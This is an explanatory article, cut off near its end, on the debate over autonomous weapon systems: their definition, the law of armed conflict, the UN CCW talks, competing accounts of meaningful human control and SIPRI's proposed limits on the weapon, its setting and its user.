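# Autonomous weapons and meaningful human control: the ethical debate and the positions of SIPRI and other institutes

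## What autonomous weapons are and which law applies to them

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Some ships' missile defences fit this definition, as do certain armed drones that circle an area until their sensors detect a target. Campaigners call these weapons "killer robots", while diplomats at the United Nations use the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS). Since about 2010, governments, humanitarian organisations and research institutes have debated whether armed forces can use them lawfully, whether it is morally acceptable to let a machine select whom it kills, and how much control people must keep. Many call for "meaningful human control", though the meaning of that phrase is disputed. The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons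 (CCW), a United Nations arms treaty. In November 2026 its parties agreed to spend two years developing an international instrument but, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), left open whether it would be legally binding.

### What happens after activation

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation whose mission includes promoting the law of war, gives a fuller definition. In its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, an autonomous weapon is one that a person activates and that then uses force in response to information from its sensors. The sensors may measure heat, light, movement, shape, speed, weight, sound or radio signals. The weapon strikes when the readings match a target profile, the set of readings that causes it to treat something as a target. A profile might consist of the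 infrared signature, speed and direction of travel typical of one kind of military vehicle.

A weapon can meet this definition whether or not it kills people, moves or uses artificial intelligence. A fixed gun that shoots down missiles qualifies. A very simple device can qualify too, since a profile may be as crude as a weight on a pressure plate. A weapon still qualifies if an operator supervises it. The United States expressly includes operator-supervised systems when it sets out its military's very similar definition.

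Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on whether a person chose the target. The United States' *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), a statement on autonomous weapon systems, gives the example of a missile that can recognise enemy tanks. The US military classes the missile as semi-autonomous if an operator picks out a particular tank and fires at it, but as autonomous if the operator sends the same missile to loiter over an area and find a tank by itself.

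The operator who picked out a tank knows which object the missile will hit, and roughly where and when. The operator who sent the missile to loiter has chosen a description, an area and a length of time, but does not know which object will match the description. That operator may still know a great deal if the description fits only one class of warship and the weapon is active for an hour over an empty stretch of sea, because few outcomes are possible. If the description is "truck" and the weapon is active for a week over a town, the number of possible outcomes is enormous. Both weapons are autonomous by definition, and most of the legal and moral difficulty comes from the difference in how well their operators can predict what they will hit.

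People also do much of the targeting work before they launch an autonomous weapon. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, writes that they choose the criteria for a category of targets, build the profile and set how close a match must be before the weapon may strike. Sari concludes that no weapon, however autonomous, selects targets entirely by itself, and that it is more useful to ask which of these tasks people perform and which they hand over.

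### Hard cases

The anti-personnel mine is the oldest and most awkward case. A soldier buries it and leaves, and it explodes when someone steps on it. The ICRC counts mines as "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons. They show what happens when a weapon has a very crude target profile, no supervisor and no time limit, although including them can look like a reason to reject the definition, since few people think of mines when they worry about killer robots. The harm mines did to civilians led most states to ban them by treaty in 1997.

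A close-in weapon system, a rapid-firing gun that defends a ship against missiles, is also autonomous. Its radar tracks incoming objects, and it fires at those that match its target profile. An operator watches and can cancel or suspend the attack. Few people object to it, because it shoots at missiles and civilians are rarely nearby.

The user knows less with the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition (an armed drone that waits over an area and dives onto a target when it finds one). According to Sari, the user can launch it into a designated area without knowing where any target is. It circles, searches for radar emissions, compares each signal with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars and dives on a match, breaking off if the radar stops transmitting. People have decided in advance that hostile radars of these types are lawful targets, assembled the library and set the required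 confidence, but the munition selects the individual radar to destroy. Sari also describes the SPICE-250, another Israeli weapon, which has a mode that compares the view from its camera with learned representations of target types. The machine's share of the decision is larger in this mode, because a radar signal is close to being what makes a radar a lawful target, while a shape in a camera image is only a proxy for it.

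A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon if its pilot picks the target and releases the missile. This is true even if the drone takes off, navigates and lands by itself, because the ICRC's definition concerns only selecting targets and applying force to them. Decision-support systems, which are software that recommends targets to a person who then decides, fall outside the definition for the same reason.

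In another case, a drone operator marks a vehicle on a screen, jamming then cuts the radio link, and the drone follows the vehicle and hits it. According to the ICRC, autonomy in "locking on" to a target that a person has already defined does not make a weapon autonomous. The definition depends on who selected the target, and the power to intervene afterwards is a separate matter. It therefore excludes this drone, which nobody can call back, but includes the ship's gun, which an operator can stop at any moment. The distinction can easily blur, however. If the drone loses the marked vehicle behind some trees and its software settles on a similar one that emerges, the machine has in effect selected a target, whatever the operator intended.

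### What exists and what armed forces have used

The best-known count of autonomous weapons is nearly a decade old. In 2017, Vincent Boulanin and Maaike Verbruggen of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), an independent institute that studies conflict and arms control, published a study of autonomy in weapons. They catalogued 381 military systems with some autonomous function, many of which used it only to move or navigate, and found 49 deployed weapon systems that could detect possible targets and attack them without human intervention. The figures are now useful mainly as a historical record that autonomous weapons were in service well before the recent advances in artificial intelligence. They cover types of weapon and their capabilities, not how often anyone used a weapon in its autonomous mode.

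According to the ICRC, armed forces typically use AWS only against missiles and other projectiles, military radars and warships. They use most of these weapons only where there are no civilians, or where barriers keep civilians out. Many of the weapons are fixed in place, and a human operator who can intervene supervises almost all of them in real time. Mines are the exception to these limits. The ICRC warns that the limits are loosening as militaries invest in swarms, in "offensive" systems such as loitering munitions, and in a wider range of targets and settings.

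Evidence that autonomous weapons have been used against people is much weaker. In 2021, a United Nations panel of experts on Libya reported that drones had attacked retreating fighters in 2020. The drones included the Kargu-2, a small Turkish loitering munition that the panel classed as a lethal autonomous weapon. The panel described what the drone's programming allowed but did not establish that any Kargu-2 had selected its own target in those attacks.

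The war in Ukraine has produced many more claims and the same difficulty. Jamming often cuts the link between pilots and small attack drones, so developers have added software that tracks a target the pilot has marked and steers the drone for the last stretch of its flight. This is the marked-vehicle case, and such a drone is not an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition. In October 2023, however, *New Scientist* reported a claim by the Ukrainian company Saker that its drones had begun finding and attacking targets without human help, on a small scale.

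Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) refers to "growing reports" that armed forces are already deploying autonomous weapons on the battlefield, but names no weapon or incident. Better evidence would be hard to get because an operator can often either choose a munition's target or leave the choice to its software. Video or wreckage may show which weapon struck and what it hit, but not whether the operator or the software selected the target. Only the operator's account or the weapon's data would settle that, and armed forces seldom publish either. Supervised use against military equipment is well documented, but for attacks in which a machine selected a person by itself, mines aside, the public record consists largely of manufacturers' statements and inferences from what a weapon can do.

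### The law of armed conflict

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, limits how parties fight wars and protects people who are not, or are no longer, taking part in the fighting. It has no general treaty on AWS, but its rules apply whatever technology is used, and the parties to the CCW reaffirmed in 2019 that IHL covers these weapons. Someone who launches an AWS can break the law, but the machine itself cannot, because the duties fall on people and on the states and armed groups they fight for.

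IHL prohibits weapons that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. It also prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, meaning that nobody can direct them at a specific military target or limit their effects as the law requires. Even if a weapon is not prohibited under these rules, each attack with it must comply with three others.

Distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and combatants gain protection once they are hors de combat (out of the fight through surrender, wounds or capture). An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank qualifies by its nature, but a utility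 truck that soldiers have taken over qualifies only through its use, and only for as long as that use lasts. In the ICRC's example, a weapon with a target profile built to strike soldiers' trucks carries a high risk of striking similar trucks full of fleeing civilians.

The proportionality rule prohibits an attack if the attacker should expect it to cause civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Destroying an enemy radar on a bare hillside raises no difficulty under this rule. If the same radar stands beside a crowded hospital, it is still a military objective, but attacking it may be unlawful. A target profile that describes only the radar would be the same in both cases.

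The rule on precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to take feasible steps to spare civilians, including doing everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful. Sari stresses in an article for the Lieber Institute that this duty applies to the individual object. Even if mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets, attackers must still do everything feasible to verify that the vehicle a sensor has detected is a launcher and not, for example, an ice-cream van.

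All three rules depend on circumstances, which can change between when a person activates an autonomous weapon and when it strikes. Outside armed conflict, for instance if police used such a weapon, human rights law applies instead, and it allows far less killing.

### How the debate reached the United Nations

SIPRI's *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* traces public concern about these weapons to 2010, when Philip Alston, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions (an independent expert who investigates unlawful killings), raised "lethal robotic technology" in a report to the General Assembly. Alston recommended safety standards, reliability tests, and proper investigation when things went wrong. In 2012 Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic went much further and called for a treaty to prohibit the development, production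 and use of "fully autonomous weapons", by which they meant robots that select targets and deliver force with no human input or only limited human supervision. They treated ships' close-in guns and automated sentry systems as forerunners of these weapons.

In a 2013 report, Alston's successor, Christof Heyns, asked states to adopt national moratoriums on "lethal autonomous robotics" and proposed that a panel of experts work out a legal framework within a year. He warned that if states waited too long, the matter would "quite literally, be taken out of human hands". He also argued that death by machine offends human dignity, an objection that has stayed relevant longer than most of the technical detail.

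These early appeals were about future weapons rather than weapons already in use. SIPRI suggests that this may explain the slow response, since the autonomous weapons that existed at the time had caused little public alarm. The focus on future weapons also left lasting confusion about whether AWS already exist. Someone who thinks of AWS as a future technology can support a total ban without expecting to lose any existing weapons, but under the ICRC's definition such a ban would remove defences that many navies already rely on.

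At the suggestion of Brazil and France, states took up the subject within the CCW. The treaty dates from 1981 and has 128 parties. It is a framework whose five protocols apply the prohibitions on indiscriminate attacks and unnecessary suffering to particular weapons: fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war. A sixth protocol could cover autonomous weapons. The parties decide by consensus, so any single nation can block a proposal, according to The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). This rule also keeps the major military powers in the talks. Informal meetings of experts ran from 2014 to 2016. The parties then set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which has discussed LAWS since 2017 and is open to all parties and to observers such as the ICRC and campaign groups.

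### The definition in the Geneva talks

The GGE spent years on what to call an autonomous weapon, and one of the main disputes was over the word "lethal", which appears in the group's mandate. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) report in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook, that China, Israel, Russia and the United States were among the few states that insisted on keeping the word. Most states wanted to delete it. They argued that lethality results from how someone uses a weapon and is not a property of the weapon, and that the word could open a loophole for systems that wound people or destroy buildings.

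The compromise kept the word "lethal" but removed most of its effect. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the working draft as of that December, does not exclude a weapon from the description just because it can be used without causing death. At the final session, in late August and early September 2026, South Korea tried to add a reference to lethal force to the opening sentence. Panama replied that IHL protects civilians from injury as well as death, and also protects their property, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the debate.

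The dispute over the word "identify" could affect which weapons the text covers. India, Japan and Singapore wanted it to cover only weapons that identify, select and engage targets. According to Bruun and colleagues, they worried that a text without "identify" would include guided missiles. New Zealand, Panama, Switzerland and the United Kingdom replied that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that the extra verb could make the scope too narrow. The word was removed from the draft in May 2025 and restored in December. With the word included, mines might fall outside the scope, because a mine plainly engages whoever steps on it but it is doubtful whether its pressure plate identifies anything. If the text requires the machine to do all three things, a government might also argue that a weapon is exempt because a person contributed in some small way to one of them. Sari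 urged the group to return to "select and engage" partly for that reason. Bruun and colleagues see both sides as motivated by their interests in which of their weapons a future instrument would cover.

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, with a working characterization of LAWS in paragraph 25. Shortly before, the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, read into the record how the group understood that characterization. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, it covers systems based on what they can do, regardless of their intended purpose or primary function, and the group had considered proposals based on those two criteria but not adopted them. A manufacturer therefore cannot take a weapon out of scope by describing it as a piloted drone that happens to have an autonomous mode.

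The paragraph also distinguishes choosing a target from choosing a profile. A weapon still counts as a LAWS if people settled the set of potential targets, or their characteristics, in advance, but not if they determined a specific target or a "specific group of targets". The chair's example of such a group was a particular formation that the people carrying out the attack had themselves identified. If people choose only a category or class of targets, and the system works out which objects within it to attack, the weapon remains within the characterization. Applied to the American example, a missile sent to find tanks would count as a LAWS, but one sent against six particular tanks would not.

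Several delegations thought the wording too loose. Bangladesh, Panama and Colombia, like the ICRC, preferred "group of specific targets", which would make it clearer that a person had determined each one. Bangladesh's delegate argued that human control should not end with defining a category. In the United Nations transcript, Ireland supported a proposal from Brazil and pointed out that the operator's original assessment becomes less reliable the longer a weapon operates and the further it travels. Neither phrase solves this problem, since six tanks that stood in an open field when an officer selected them may be in the middle of a village by the time the missile arrives.

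## What "meaningful human control" means

"Meaningful human control" is the usual name for the demand that people understand and influence each use of force enough for the decision to be really theirs. An officer who picks out six tanks in an open field as a missile's targets has some control over what it will hit. If the tanks drive into a village before the missile strikes, it is less clear that the officer has enough control.

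### Origin of the phrase

The phrase "meaningful human control" first appeared in *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper on British policy by Article 36, a London organisation that works to reduce the harm weapons cause. British ministers had promised Parliament that weapons would always remain under human control. In 2011, however, the Ministry of Defence had issued a doctrine note about unmanned aircraft that search an area for a given type of target. The note called it "only a small technical step" to let such an aircraft fire based on its own sensor data, and considered this legal if the system assessed the legal principles properly. Somebody would still launch the aircraft and tell it what to look for, so a minister could call it human-controlled. Article 36 objected that people set some parameters for every mission, and that this alone is clearly not enough.

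The word "meaningful" excludes two situations, which Article 36 (2014) described in a memorandum for diplomats. In one, a weapon moves around freely and kills people without reporting back to anyone. In the other, a person presses a "fire button" every time a light comes on, with no other information. This person causes every shot but has no basis for refusing one. With the roaming weapon, the worry is that nobody might answer for its mistakes, because the people who built and launched it could all say they never chose the victims.

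The 2013 paper also named three requirements for each individual attack. First, operators and planners need adequate information about the target area, the mission's objectives, why any particular object has been suggested as a target, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects. Second, an operator must take a positive action to start the attack. Third, the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. One attack may include several targets, but Article 36 considers that control stops being meaningful if the weapon goes on to further attacks that each need fresh thought about the target and its surroundings.

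### Four accounts of control

In a background paper for the Geneva talks, Article 36 (2016) expanded these requirements into four "key elements":

- technology that behaves as expected, seldom fails and makes sense to the people who use it;
- accurate information for users about the result they want, the weapon and the place where it will operate;
- a person who judges and acts while that information is still fresh, with some means of stepping in later;
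- accountability for the commander and for those who build and maintain the weapon.

All four are matters of degree, and the paper sets no threshold for any of them. Predictability, for example, depends on the environment as much as on the weapon. A large stretch of sea may be easier to understand than a small area on land. But Article 36 concludes that, in equally complex environments, a larger area or a longer time always means less control, partly because the commander's aims may change after launch.

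*Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015), a working paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, starts from how armed forces already use weapons and identifies three components of meaningful human control. First, operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons. Second, they have enough information to ensure that their action is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context. Third, proper design, testing and training give them effective control over the weapon.

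This standard is less demanding than it may sound. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range may have only seconds to decide, and everything the pilot knows about the target comes from sensors and computers. Horowitz and Scharre count this as meaningful control because the pilot combines the sensor data with knowledge of the weapon and the situation to judge whether to fire. They do not require that the operator be able to call the weapon back after launch.

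Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, base their account on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. In that theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with agoraphobia may see every reason to go out and help a stranger in the street and still be unable to do it, so their decisions do not respond to reasons in the way that responsibility requires. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous weapon as part of the process through which people act, and they set two conditions that the people and the machine must meet together.

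Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. Whether it does depends partly on what it would do if the facts were different. Suppose that soldiers may strike a building only if there are no children in it. The system tracks that reason only if it would have detected any children inside and withheld the strike. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without error, but did so by detecting snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A weapon with a similar flaw could hit only lawful targets for months and still not be under meaningful human control.

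Their other condition, tracing, is that the system's actions must be traceable to at least one person involved in its design or operation who understands the system and their own responsibility for it. That person need not be in control at the moment of harm. A drunk driver may be unable to steer when the car crashes, but is responsible for having chosen to drink. The reasons that the system tracks could also be those of its designers or of legislators rather than the operator's. Human control does not make a weapon's use right, since a system can track the reasons of people with bad aims.

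Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, worked backwards from the main objections to autonomous weapons to three roles that people must always keep. As a "fail-safe actor", a person prevents a malfunctioning weapon from attacking civilians or causing excessive harm. As an "accountability attractor", a person is placed so that criminal responsibility can attach to someone if the weapon breaks the law. As a "moral agency enactor", a person makes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property, so that no machine makes them. To turn these roles into rules, they adapted five levels of control from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

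1. A person selects the targets and starts any attack.
2. A program suggests alternative targets and a person chooses which to attack.
3. A program selects targets and a person must approve them before the attack.
4. A program selects and attacks targets, and a supervisor can override it.
5. A program selects and attacks targets according to the goals of the mission, with no human involvement after activation.

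Amoroso and Tamburrini would make levels one and two the default for every weapon. States could agree on exceptions, depending on what a weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. Level four might be acceptable for a gun that only shoots down incoming missiles, while a weapon's ability to loiter or learn would be a reason for stricter control.

### A strike approved in seconds

Suppose software analysing drone footage of a town marks a truck as a rocket launcher and recommends a strike. The operator has ten seconds to approve or reject the strike, and approves it. Because a person made the decision, the software is a decision-support system and the weapon is not autonomous, but the strike may still fall short of meaningful human control.

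In Article 36's account, whether human control is meaningful depends largely on what the operator knows. An operator who sees only a red box and a confidence score has little more control than the person who presses a button when a light comes on. But ten seconds may be plenty of time to decide for an operator who has watched the street for an hour, can see why the software marked a particular truck, and knows how far the blast will reach.

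Horowitz and Scharre would probably be more lenient, since the fighter pilot in their example has no more time and relies just as heavily on machines. They also let operators rely on decisions made by others. A trained operator could pass without watching the street if staff had already established that the vehicles there were military. But Horowitz and Scharre rule out blind trust, so an operator who approved every recommendation by reflex would fail.

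Whether the strike meets the tracking condition depends on what would have happened if the truck had been carrying a family. If the software would still have marked the truck and the operator would still have approved the strike, it was not under meaningful human control, however conscientious the operator felt. But if the software would reliably have recognised the family, and the commander who adopted it understood its limits, the strike could satisfy both tracking and tracing even though the operator approved it without looking.

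On Amoroso and Tamburrini's scale, the strike is at level three, below their default. They would accept approval alone where people chose the target during planning and the operator only confirms that nothing has changed, or in places such as deserts or the high seas if no civilians are present. A truck that software has just found in a town fits neither exception, so the strike would not meet their standard even with a well-informed operator. To reach level two, the software would have to offer several targets for the operator to choose from, but it is doubtful that this would help much if the operator still had only ten seconds.

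### A strike that nobody approves

Suppose a commander knows from fresh reconnaissance that a patch of desert five kilometres wide contains several enemy air-defence radars and no civilians. The commander launches a loitering munition that attacks only radars of that type, stays within the patch and destroys itself after fifteen minutes if it finds nothing. Nobody approves the strike after launch or can call the munition back, and the commander does not know which radar it will hit.

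Horowitz and Scharre would easily accept this strike because the commander understands the weapon and made an informed decision. Article 36 would probably accept it too, despite its earlier remark that setting parameters is not sufficient. In its 2014 memorandum, Article 36 discusses sensor-fused weapons, which search a limited area for the heat of a vehicle's engine and strike the first match. It argues that if the area is small and fixed and the time is short, a commander should know enough to predict the effects and apply the law.

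The strike satisfies the tracing condition, because the commander understands the munition and is plainly responsible for launching it. Whether it satisfies the tracking condition is less clear. If a family drove up and camped beside a radar, the munition would strike anyway, because it detects only radio signals. One could argue that the commander is part of the system and would not have launched if the reconnaissance had shown a family. The answer then depends on how many unexpected changes the system must be able to respond to. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave people to set a reasonable threshold for each purpose.

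Amoroso and Tamburrini would probably reject the strike. It is at level five, which they consider incompatible with meaningful human control unless the limits on space and time are so strict that targeting decisions are reliably traceable to a person. They accept a salvo of missiles against one particular line of tanks, because the missiles only divide up targets that a person has already identified. The British Brimstone missile has a mode in which it searches for a target inside a box that the operator has drawn. They call this a borderline case, but find that it lacks a link between the operator and the choice of target. They add that the Royal Air Force had to modify Brimstone so that a person could select targets by laser, because the rules of engagement in Afghanistan did not allow the autonomous mode. The Royal Air Force made this change for an unusually complex conflict, so it is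 weak evidence about a strike in an empty desert.

On most of these accounts, the commander in the desert could have more control than the operator in the town, although only the operator approved a strike. A law that required only human approval could therefore forbid the commander's careful strike while permitting the operator's rushed one.

### The loop, control and judgement

Military writers often describe the human role by its place in a "loop" of decisions. A person in the loop must approve each attack. A person on the loop supervises the weapon and can stop it, while a person out of the loop can neither supervise nor stop it once it is active. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* roughly equates being in the loop with the American category of semi-autonomous weapons, and being on the loop with operator-supervised ones.

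These terms describe a person's position, not how much the person knows or can do, so the person with the light and the button still counts as in the loop. A supervisor on the loop may not even have a real chance to intervene if the weapon acts faster than people can think. Amoroso and Tamburrini also warn that automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, gets worse when a person's only task is to overrule decisions the machine has already made.

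Control also differs from judgement. Judgement means deciding whether an attack is lawful and right, and control is the power to put that decision into effect. Someone who realises that an attack is wrong but cannot stop it has judgement without control. Article 36 argues that the law of armed conflict requires human judgement about each attack, and therefore some form of control to act on it. The GGE's formula, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", includes both.

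### The American standard

American policy refers only to judgement. The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 (2023) requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department first issued the directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, and kept this standard when it revised the text in January 2023.

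The word "appropriate" allows the level of judgement to vary with the weapon and the situation, and sets no minimum. The sentence is also about design, so a weapon can comply by allowing people to exercise judgement, whether or not they do so in a particular attack. The directive also requires realistic testing, training and procedures. The munition in the desert would easily meet this standard, because the commander exercised judgement in deciding to launch it.

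The text may soon change. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. A week later US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, concerned that a hasty revision could shorten testing or limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise human judgement. The deadline passed in early September, and the department does not appear to have published a new version since, so the January 2023 wording is the latest known.

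The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would put the standard into law by requiring the department to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. This goes further than requiring weapons to be designed to allow such judgement. But the bill does not explain what that judgement would look like, as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out.

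### Whether the phrase is too vague for law

Horowitz and Scharre warned that "meaningful human control" could become an "empty platitude" if nobody defined it, and might lead to bad policy. Article 36, which has elsewhere called the phrase a "placeholder", replies that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" control would be just as vague until states decide which elements of control they require.

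This is a good answer to anyone who prefers the American wording. The law also contains other open terms. Commanders have to apply the proportionality rule, for example, even though no formula fixes the point at which civilian harm becomes "excessive". But the disagreement about control extends to ordinary uses of existing weapons such as the Brimstone, so two states could sign the same sentence and go on using quite different weapons. A treaty would also need something more specific, such as Amoroso and Tamburrini's levels or the limits that SIPRI proposes on the weapon, its setting and its user.

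Some critics also doubt that the phrase adds anything to existing law. The Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway* makes this point about the information requirement, because the law of armed conflict already requires attackers to inform themselves about the target, its location and the weapon's effects. Horowitz and Scharre ask what problem would remain if an autonomous weapon could meet every existing rule. Their possible answers include the risk that nobody would be accountable if it malfunctioned.

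Article 36's answer is to require human control over each individual attack. The rules on proportionality and precautions apply to each attack, but the law does not specify how large an attack can be, and one attack may include several strikes on several vehicles. As weapons operate over wider areas for longer, a government could describe a week of strikes across a province as a single attack and assess it only once. The whole operation might then pass as lawful even though some of the strikes would have failed a separate assessment. This is a real gap, and the requirement would guard against it, but states would still have to agree where one attack ends and the next begins. Article 36 concedes that its key elements do not immediately settle that.

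### Weapons that armed forces already use

A strict definition could rule out weapons that hardly anyone objects to. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that campaigns for limits on military robots, proposed that commanders must have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area, time to deliberate, and a means of quickly suspending or aborting the attack. Horowitz and Scharre objected that people have fought without perfect awareness of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult, and that a rock can't be called back once it is thrown. They argued that a standard nobody has ever met in war can't be used to explain what is new about autonomy. They also counted at least 30 countries with defensive systems that fire at incoming missiles, rockets or aircraft under human supervision, without anyone approving each shot.

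This objection is stronger against the committee's wording than against the idea of meaningful human control. Article 36 asked only for "adequate" information, which Horowitz and Scharre themselves prefer. Amoroso and Tamburrini would let states agree to exempt missile defences.

The opposite risk is that a definition required to permit every weapon now in service cannot be used to show that any of them is badly controlled. Article 36 pointed out that a sensor-fused weapon searching for a hot engine might also find a tractor, a lorry or a school bus, and that neither manufacturers nor governments had published information on which civilian objects would match. Many armed forces also once regarded anti-personnel mines as normal weapons.

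### Control spread over many people

The accounts that focus on an operator may be wrong about where control lies. In *Autonomous weapons* (2018), an ICRC blog post, the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof used a targeting mission with a crewed weapon to ask whether the operator has the control that people usually assume. In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, Ekelhof (2019) argued that abstract concepts are of little use if they ignore how armed forces operate. On this view, military control has always been spread over a chain of people rather than held by one operator.

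Horowitz and Scharre describe a case that illustrates the point, although they draw a different conclusion from it. In a planned air strike on a fixed target, commanders, lawyers and other staff may authorise the strike before the pilot takes off. The pilot who releases the weapon has not selected the target, and all the information in the cockpit comes from sensors and computers. The pilot resembles the person at the button, but few people would say the strike was out of human control. Ekelhof concludes that meaningful human control is neither the only nor the best way to describe the human role or to govern autonomous weapons.

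Most of the accounts allow for a chain of people. Roff and Moyes (2016) argue in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* that people exercise control before a conflict through design and training, during it through decisions about attacks, and afterwards by holding someone accountable. Horowitz and Scharre hold each person responsible for their own part in an attack, and the tracing condition requires only one suitable person somewhere in the chain.

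If the analyst, the lawyer, the programmer and the pilot each understand only their own part of an attack, all of them may do their jobs properly without anyone having judged the attack as a whole. Article 36 therefore requires that knowledge of the aim, the weapon and the context be brought together at some point so that a person can make an informed judgement. A planned air strike can meet this requirement if one commander reviews the whole plan.

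The Dutch government has defended a "wider loop", in which commanders can exercise meaningful human control when they plan an attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept that this may work for fixed targets that planners know about in advance, but not for targets that appear during a mission. They also object that the wider loop places no restraint on the weapon after launch. A newer model of the Harpy, an Israeli munition that hunts for radars, can loiter for up to nine hours. In that time the enemy could move a radar from an empty hillside to the street outside a school without anyone in the chain of command noticing.

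## SIPRI's practical account: limits on the weapon, the setting and the user

A commander who launches a munition to hunt for radars for nine hours cannot know exactly what it will hit, because that depends on what its sensors detect after launch. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint report by SIPRI and the ICRC, treats this uncertainty as the core problem with AWS and proposes three kinds of measures to reduce it: limits on the weapon, on where it operates, and on how its user interacts with it. The report grew out of a two-day workshop in Stockholm in June 2019, where experts tried out different controls in realistic fictional attacks on land, at sea and in the air.

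### Unpredictability as the problem to be controlled

An autonomous weapon attacks in response to its surroundings, so its user knows only what sort of thing it will attack, within what area and over what period. Boulanin and colleagues trace this unpredictability to two sources, the environment and software based on machine learning. The environment affects even the simplest weapons. A weapon that follows a fixed rule, "if x happens, do y", may work exactly as designed, but its effects are still hard to foresee because nobody knows when x will happen or who will be nearby. Machine learning adds to the problem because people often cannot foresee or explain how the software works. A weapon that keeps learning after activation has been called "unpredictable by design".

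Some experts at the workshop thought that engineers might one day build weapons able to cope with changing circumstances, and that users would then need less control. Others argued that the law requires people to make certain judgements themselves, however good the machine is. Both groups accepted the same three kinds of measure as a minimum, which makes the scheme useful in negotiations between governments that disagree on this question. The agreement may not last, because the first group sees the measures as a response to today's technology and would presumably relax them as weapons improved.

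Unpredictability matters for legal, ethical and operational reasons. The law requires users to limit the effects of an attack, and they cannot limit effects they cannot foresee. The ethical concern is that a strike may come hours after the user's decision, in a place the user has not seen and for reasons the user does not understand, so the user may feel less responsible for it. Operationally, an unpredictable weapon may hit friendly troops, attack a decoy or undermine the commander's strategy.

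Boulanin and colleagues set two general requirements. Users must have "reasonable certainty" about the weapon's effects in the place where they use it, and they must exercise judgement and intent over the use of force in each attack. Certainty alone would not be enough, because a user could be certain that a bomb will destroy a crowded hospital.

### Limits on the weapon

Limits on the weapon restrict what it may attack, where it may go, how long it stays active and how much damage it can do. Engineers build some of these into the design, and users set others before launch.

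The type of target matters most. Warships and incoming missiles are military by nature, so a user may reasonably assume that anything matching their narrow profile will remain a lawful target throughout the attack. A bridge is a military objective only in some circumstances, and its shape does not show whether those circumstances still hold. Users can also put schools and hospitals on a no-strike list, although this protects only places that someone has already mapped.

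Limits on area and time reduce the number of things that can change before a strike. A user can fix the weapon in one place, steer its movements by remote control, or switch it off after a set period. To judge the likely damage, the user also needs to know the number and type of munitions the weapon can deliver. A fail-safe can make the weapon stop, return to a chosen area or destroy itself if it malfunctions or leaves its permitted area.

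The legal reason for these limits is that they help users direct attacks at lawful targets and estimate the harm to civilians. The limits also have an ethical purpose, since they can prevent the weapons from targeting people, the use that Boulanin and colleagues consider most troubling. Armed forces have long applied such limits. They strictly define the targets and operating conditions of every existing AWS, and typically let the weapon attack by itself only where people would react too slowly, as in defence against missiles.

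Boulanin and colleagues doubt that limits on the weapon alone could ensure lawful attacks in most modern combat, because a person or object can gain or lose legal protection in a moment without any change in heat, shape or speed.

### Limits on the setting

Users can also control the environment by choosing a place without civilians or by keeping civilians out while the weapon is active. At sea and in the air, armed forces can declare and enforce exclusion zones. On land, they can put up barriers and warning signs or broadcast spoken warnings. Crews of air-defence systems already use radio to tell civilian aircraft and ships to stay away.

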